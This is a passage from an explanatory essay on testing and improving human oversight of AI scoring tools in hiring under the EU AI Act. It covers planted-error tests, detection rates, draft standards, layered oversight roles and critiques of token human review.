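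The company has to repeat the test when the software changes. Peh and colleagues say a new model needs a new version of the test, because small changes can affect which mistakes a model makes. In one of their tasks, adding six facts to the materials cut the rate of a typical mistake from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10. If an update fixes misread dates but introduces mistakes about licenses, a test full of misread dates will no longer measure how well managers catch the software's errors.

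### Testing for unfair outputs

The procedure is the same for unfair scores, except that the company has to agree on a fairness standard before it can label any scores. It could plant unfair scores by subtracting nine points from the scores of applicants who took parental leave. If every applicant in the test who took leave had an unfair score, a manager could get a perfect result by flagging every application that mentions leave. So the test also needs applicants who took leave and were scored correctly, including some with low scores.

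Two people should label the cases independently. If they disagree about a case under the written standard, the company can report it separately but shouldn't drop it, because the remaining cases would be the easiest and the managers would look better at catching errors than they are. The company should also report a result for each kind of unfairness. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues ask whether a fairness monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one type of violation. The same doubt applies to a person who catches penalties for parental leave but not for a résumé's layout.

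To test whether overseers catch group unfairness, each test item has to be a whole set of scores. Forty biased sets of 100 applicants each would require 4,000 applicants, whom the company would probably have to simulate. It should give these sets to the analyst who watches the overall pattern, not to a manager who sees one score at a time.

### Checklists or experiments

A regulator has to decide how much testing to demand. Langer and colleagues describe options ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether overseers detect errors and intervene correctly. A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training, has been made aware of her tendency to trust AI too much, and has a stop button.

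*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers employers guiding questions of this type for hiring, such as how they train overseers to interpret outputs, whether the interface is designed to reduce automation bias, and whether more than one person oversees each case. These questions may reveal that an employer has forgotten something, but good answers don't show what share of errors its overseers catch.

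Overseers' awareness that an AI makes errors is a particularly poor measure of whether they catch them. In the experiment with the invented disease, people who knew roughly how often the AI was wrong still accepted many of its wrong answers.

Checklists take little work, but it is hard to say when one is complete. Langer and colleagues note that one could keep adding requirements about an overseer's skills or maximum shift length. Experiments give direct evidence, but they need people who know how to run and analyze them, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after every update or change of staff. Testing two screens with 1,000 scores each, at three minutes per score, would take 100 hours of managers' time, not counting preparation of the cases. This would be hard for a small company, and Langer and colleagues worry that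 uncertainty about compliance could discourage such companies from using AI at all.

One proposal is to combine checklists with experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give clear enough results. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. If the manager has her certificate and the screen displays its warning, every box is ticked and nobody orders an experiment. It seems better to choose the method according to what is being checked. An auditor can inspect a stop button, but a claim that people detect errors needs at least a small test with known errors. The provider could run one large test for all its customers, and each customer could then check whether its own managers do much worse under their normal workload.

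While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in *The Parliament Magazine* recommended making randomized trials of human oversight a mandatory part of the assessment of high-risk systems. It also recommended against using a system in its current form if a trial showed that overseers couldn't prevent its biases. Article 14 as adopted contains no such requirement.

Even a good experiment doesn't establish how effective oversight needs to be. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that this threshold is hard to set when there is no ground truth for "safe enough". A modest minimum would be that oversight does less harm than having none. Suppose again that every correct flag fixes a wrong score and every false alarm makes a correct one wrong. Without oversight, 40 of the 200 scores in the test are wrong, compared with 32 with the old screen and 56 with the new one. If both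 kinds of mistake are equally bad, only the old screen meets the minimum, even though the new one has a higher catch rate.

Langer and colleagues warn that without any concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A company could always justify its arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

### The state of the standards

Official standards could eventually narrow this gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonized standards turn the Act's legal requirements into technical specifications that help providers show compliance, and one on human oversight is in development. The European standards bodies' *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small expert group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

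The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was published on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to the German standards institute's listing, *DIN's AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents, also published by DIN, includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias". Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such testing, but the clause shares a single page with several others, so it can't contain a detailed test procedure. If the final version tests only whether people follow wrong outputs, an overseer who rejects everything will pass, so it would need to count false alarms as well.

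The draft is also meant mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It isn't specific to any sector, so it can't set a realistic error rate or workload for hiring managers. Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority, so the delivery company will still have to find out for itself whether its managers catch errors well enough.

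The international counterpart is *ISO/IEC's Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. It is meant for all types of organizations, but it offers guidance, which is less useful to an auditor who needs a requirement that a company can fail. Some national authorities have published interim advice. For example, *AESIA's Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives practical recommendations to use until the harmonized standards are approved.

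*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until December 2027, when the high-risk duties start to apply to recruitment, only contracts can settle whether human oversight is real. The delivery company's contract for the new screen could require the vendor to supply verified test cases, announce updates that change how the software reads résumés, and accept a return if d′ doesn't improve by an agreed amount in a test large enough to detect that improvement.

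## Using the diagnosis to design better oversight

A company that knows its managers miss 40% of errors needs to know why they miss them before it can choose what to change. This applies even to training courses and warning banners, which are tempting because they are inexpensive and auditors can see them. The framework by Langer and colleagues distinguishes poor sensitivity from a badly placed threshold, and poor sensitivity can itself have several causes.

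### Finding the cause

Suppose the delivery company tests its managers on three kinds of error. It then gives its best manager the same screen without a time limit. Finally, it also lets her play the recordings and see how the software would score each applicant without the parental leave. She and her colleagues flag 10% of error-free scores throughout.

| Hit rate | Misread dates | Garbled transcripts | Leave penalties |
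|---|---|---|---|
| All managers, normal workload | 60% | 25% | 12% |
| Best manager, same screen, no time limit | 90% | 27% | 13% |
| Best manager, no time limit, extra evidence | 90% | 80% | 75% |

Skill and time make a large difference in catching misread dates, so the company could train its managers, hire better ones or give them fewer cases. Testing ordinary managers without a time limit would show whether they need more skill or more time. These changes would do little to catch the other two kinds of error. Even the best manager is almost guessing about leave penalties until she has something to compare the score with.

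The threshold for objecting is a separate problem from the ability to spot errors. A manager like Paul, who can tell errors from sound scores but rarely objects, needs a reason to object more often.

| Cause | Sign in a test | Remedy | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence isn't on the screen | Even the best overseer has low sensitivity | Show the source material | Warnings, training |
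| The evidence exists only across many cases | Single outputs look normal, but totals show a pattern | Have an analyst monitor the totals | More time per output |
| The overseer lacks skill | Colleagues do well with the same screen and workload | Practice with feedback, checking tools, other staff | Reminders to be careful |
| The overseer lacks time or attention | The same person does well when unhurried | Fewer cases, breaks, more varied work | Training |
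| The threshold is too high | Good sensitivity, few flags | Clear costs, a rule for objecting, protection for those who object | Error-spotting courses |
| The threshold is too low | Good sensitivity, many false alarms | Clear costs, a second check of each flag | Warnings about AI errors |
| The overseer can't act | Errors remain after she flags them | Authority and a working override | Anything aimed at detection |
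| Nobody can detect the errors well enough | Low sensitivity with the best evidence and staff | Restrict the use or change the system | Another overseer |

### Better evidence and more practice

If the overseer lacks the evidence, the company can provide it or give the job to someone who already has it. To look across many cases, the company can review a sample of past decisions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 transcripts are badly garbled. An analyst who checks 100 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding one or more, which is enough to reveal the problem. But she will find only about three, and the other roughly 27 applicants will keep their wrong scores unless the company then looks for them.

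The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns about this weakness in sampling and recommends representative samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The company should also keep checking some high-confidence cases.

For overseers who have the evidence but use it badly, EDPS recommends training that includes examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them. It also describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into the images X-ray screeners are checking and immediately tells them whether they caught each one. This gives screeners practice and measures their performance, but EDPS gives no figures for how much the technique improves detection.

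Another option is the *four-eyes principle*, under which a second person also checks the case. If two managers each catch 60% of misread dates and flag 10% of sound scores, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will flag 84% of the errors and 19% of the sound scores. Their joint d′ is about 1.9, compared with 1.5 for one manager. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 40%, together they catch 64%, hardly more than the 60% one careful manager catches alone. They also gain little if both lack the same evidence. Keeping each manager's verdict from the other helps, since the first judgment can otherwise influence the second.

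### Making it reasonable to object

An overseer can't set her threshold well unless she is told how bad each kind of mistake is. A company can explain the formula for the best threshold to its staff in a simpler form. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, she should flag a score when she thinks the chance of an error is above 1 / (k + 1). That is 20% if a miss is four times as bad, and 5% if it is 19 times as bad. Many people would wait until they were fairly sure, which is far too high a threshold in both cases.

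Few people can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 20% chance, so the company should turn the number into a rule. For example, managers could play the recording whenever the sound is poor and a sentence in the transcript makes no sense. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for clearer guidelines on when to override AI advice. It also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would show a manager whether she objects too rarely or mostly on behalf of one group.

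Oversight rules achieve little if objecting can damage someone's career. EDPS describes a system that Polish job centers used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands for welfare repayments, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they sent, and many sent them without proper review. The Polish advisers needed protection and real authority to override the system, and the Australian staff also needed time and a reason to review the notices.

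The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), on platform work, offers a legal model. According to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), Article 10 requires qualified staff to monitor and regularly evaluate platforms' automated systems, and gives these staff special protection from adverse treatment. The directive concerns people who work through digital platforms, so it probably wouldn't protect a manager who hires dispatchers, but her employer could adopt the same rule.

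### Three layers of oversight in hiring

No single person at the delivery company is well placed to catch both Tomasz's garbled transcript and a pattern of low scores for non-native speakers. Besides real-time and systemic oversight, Gaube and colleagues describe a third layer, compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual obligations. One person can fill more than one of these roles.

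In their hiring example, a hiring manager, a technician and a compliance officer fill the three roles. For the delivery company, the division would look like this:

| | Hiring manager (real-time) | Technician (systemic) | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Recordings, transcripts and warnings about sound quality | Performance and fairness figures for many applicants | Reports from the other two |
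| Can see Tomasz's transcript error? | Yes, if she checks the recording | Not from the totals | Only if someone reports it |
| Can see lower scores for non-native speakers? | Hardly, from single cases | Yes, if the data identify the group | Only if someone reports it |
| Possible response | Ignore the score and assess him herself | Warn the others or stop the system | Decide whether it is a fairness issue, stop the system, propose a fix |

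The layers depend on one another. Suppose the technician finds that non-native speakers score five points lower on average. The technician can't tell from the total scores whether the software garbles their words or their answers are worse. If managers correct 40 transcripts from each group and the scores rise by four points for non-native speakers and half a point for native speakers, transcription errors cause most of the gap. The compliance officer can then judge that specific problem.

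Reports also have to pass between the layers. If ten managers each find three garbled transcripts and quietly correct the scores, 30 applicants get fair treatment, but nobody learns that the software has a problem. The next applicant with a garbled transcript will get an unfair score if their manager is too rushed to check it.

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting such an arrangement. One part covers the task, including the AI system's known weaknesses, the people who use it and the rules they work under. Another covers each layer of oversight, including its goals, tools, staff, authority and reporting lines. The last part sets out how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. Companies can leave out anything irrelevant.

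In the hiring case, the template revealed that responsibility was unclear, because each of the two overseers could leave a problem to the other. This is easy to miss in a policy that says "two people review the system". The company could prevent it by naming who must act on each kind of warning and who takes over when that person is away.

The completed hiring template also has a problem that better role descriptions wouldn't solve. The hiring manager answers to her group leader for filling the job quickly, but as overseer she has to slow down when a transcript looks wrong. The template also tells all overseers to intervene at their own discretion, guided by their training and duties. It doesn't say how poor a transcript must be before a manager should ignore the score, so a company can complete the form and still leave each manager to choose her own threshold.

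### Oversight as a job

Even a well-designed oversight role can be so dull that nobody does it well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, running four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had grading experience. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

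Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient and their goal unachievable. Many felt unsupported by the AI or saw the task as extra work, and some were bored, tired, stressed or unsure what their responsibilities were. Some felt so responsible for mistakes that they would have finished the work in their free time.

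On reflection, they preferred to choose which answers to check. Some looked for extreme or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse, and some looked for students who might have failed because of an AI error. Others just wanted to check the easiest or most fun answers. That makes the job more pleasant, but there is no reason to think that entertaining answers are more likely to be wrongly graded.

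One participant looked for answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another tried to stop students from failing unfairly and had a better time. Similarly, in the pay studies by Jakob and colleagues, people questioned denied raises more readily than granted ones. If overseers generally prefer to correct errors that hurt someone, a company may have to explicitly assign people to look for undeserved high scores.

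The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. They sorted answers by importance or difficulty and added progress bars and ways to discuss odd answers with colleagues. Two groups removed the button for accepting each individual grade, because the button encouraged them to regrade everything. Removing it may reduce the workload, but it makes accepting a grade the default, which could lead people to miss more errors.

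Faas and colleagues used an existing theory of what makes work satisfying to turn these ideas into 12 design considerations, including varied skills, a clear role, feedback, contact with colleagues and a manageable workload. The study is better evidence about what makes oversight unpleasant than about what makes it accurate, because it didn't measure how many errors people caught. Its 12 participants, several of them students, also can't represent hiring managers or doctors.

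The delivery company could still use it to plan an afternoon. A manager with four hours for 100 applications has 2.4 minutes for each, too little to replay many recordings. She could instead spend eight minutes on each of 25 and half a minute on each of the rest, which would take just under four hours. About 15 of the 25 could be applications with scores near the cut-off or poor recordings, and she should pick the other ten at random so that she sometimes finds errors nobody expected. She could spend the next morning interviewing applicants, both for a change of task and to keep up her knowledge of the job.

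### When detection can't be made good enough

Sometimes the best remedy is to prevent errors instead of asking people to detect them. In the earlier example of 1,000 interview scores, 30 of the 50 wrong ones came from the 100 poor recordings. The company could stop the software from scoring poor recordings and have a person assess those applicants instead, so nobody would have to notice a small gray icon late in the afternoon. At ten minutes each, the assessments would take about 17 hours. If the assessors judged all 100 applicants correctly, 20 wrong scores would remain among the other 900.

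A restriction like this works when the company can predict where the system fails. Gaube and colleagues give a similar example from radiology, where a hospital committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients. The company could also invite people based on high scores alone but have a manager read every application that would otherwise be rejected. This protects applicants with undeservedly low scores but doesn't prevent undeserved invitations.

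If the errors are harmful and nobody can predict or detect them, the company should change the system or stop using it. EDPS goes further for fundamentally flawed systems and argues that companies should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright. An overseer can correct a misread date, but she can't correct a reading of someone's face if faces don't reveal who will be a good dispatcher.

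### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green doubts that improving oversight should start with redesigning the overseer's role. In a 2022 paper, he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask of them. As a result, he argued, the policies give a false sense of security and make faulty algorithms look legitimate, while vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility for the harm. Green therefore wants institutions, rather than individual overseers, to be the main check on government algorithms.

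The second flaw would matter even if overseers caught some errors. Suppose an agency would have rejected a system that wrongly refuses benefits to 5% of applicants, but approves it because an official will review each refusal. If the official catches half of the errors, 2.5% of applicants are still wrongly refused, but without the oversight policy this system would have refused no one. Whether the policy does harm therefore depends on what the agency would have done without it.

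EDPS makes a similar case by listing 12 mistaken assumptions about automated decisions. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person. Seven concern how people and systems interact, including the beliefs that explanations improve oversight and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The other three are that overseers know what to do, can do it and have the right intentions.

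The examples show that each assumption can fail, but not how often, and some are weak evidence. The account of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments, cites a blog post. An audit of a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but that proves little unless we know how often the recommendations were right.

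There is stronger evidence that oversight can make a system look legitimate without making it better. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human, but this gap disappeared when a human had the final say, even if that human barely reviewed the recommendation.

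According to an earlier abstract from the Tinbergen Institute (2025), the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which people also rated legal decisions made by a human and an AI together about as fair as decisions made by a human alone.

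Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight leads people to accept a flawed algorithm. The experiments measured how fair people thought the decisions were, so they don't show that brief reviews are ineffective. But they suggest that public opinion won't push companies toward careful oversight. If applicants are as satisfied with a ten-second check as with a ten-minute one, a company that mainly wants to reassure them has no reason to pay for the longer one.

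### What tested oversight has achieved

Even if all this is true, oversight that has passed a test can still be defended. Green's first point is about what people can do under existing policies, and people's ability to catch errors varies greatly with the evidence they have. EDPS wants better oversight as one of several safeguards, with public evaluation and approval before anyone uses the system, and standard measures of how well overseers perform. A company that had to publish its overseers' hit and false alarm rates would find it harder to use their presence to justify a bad system.

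The best field evidence that people and algorithms can reduce harm together comes from child protection. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly varied whether workers could see an algorithmic tool's score when they decided which reports about families to follow up. When workers had the tool, fewer children came to harm and racial disparities shrank. Their discussions also shifted toward topics that complemented the tool's information, which suggests they weren't just copying the score.

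That result is important because it involves real decisions about real children. But the experiment compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, so it shows that an algorithm can improve human decisions, not that humans catch an algorithm's errors. To test whether they do, researchers would also need to know what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone.

In the recruitment study *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, human oversight removed some of the algorithm's bias, but doing without the algorithm would have removed slightly more. In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals who knew that their system discriminated still favored men.

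The evidence for matching remedies to causes is weaker still. Experiments support some of the steps, such as showing people where extracted information came from or giving them feedback, but they don't establish that a company does better by diagnosing the problem first. To test this directly, researchers could assess overseers at several workplaces, give half of the workplaces the remedy that fits their results and the other half a standard training course, and then assess everyone again with new errors. If overseers given the matched remedies caught no more errors than the others for the same number of false alarms, the diagnosis wouldn't be worth doing.
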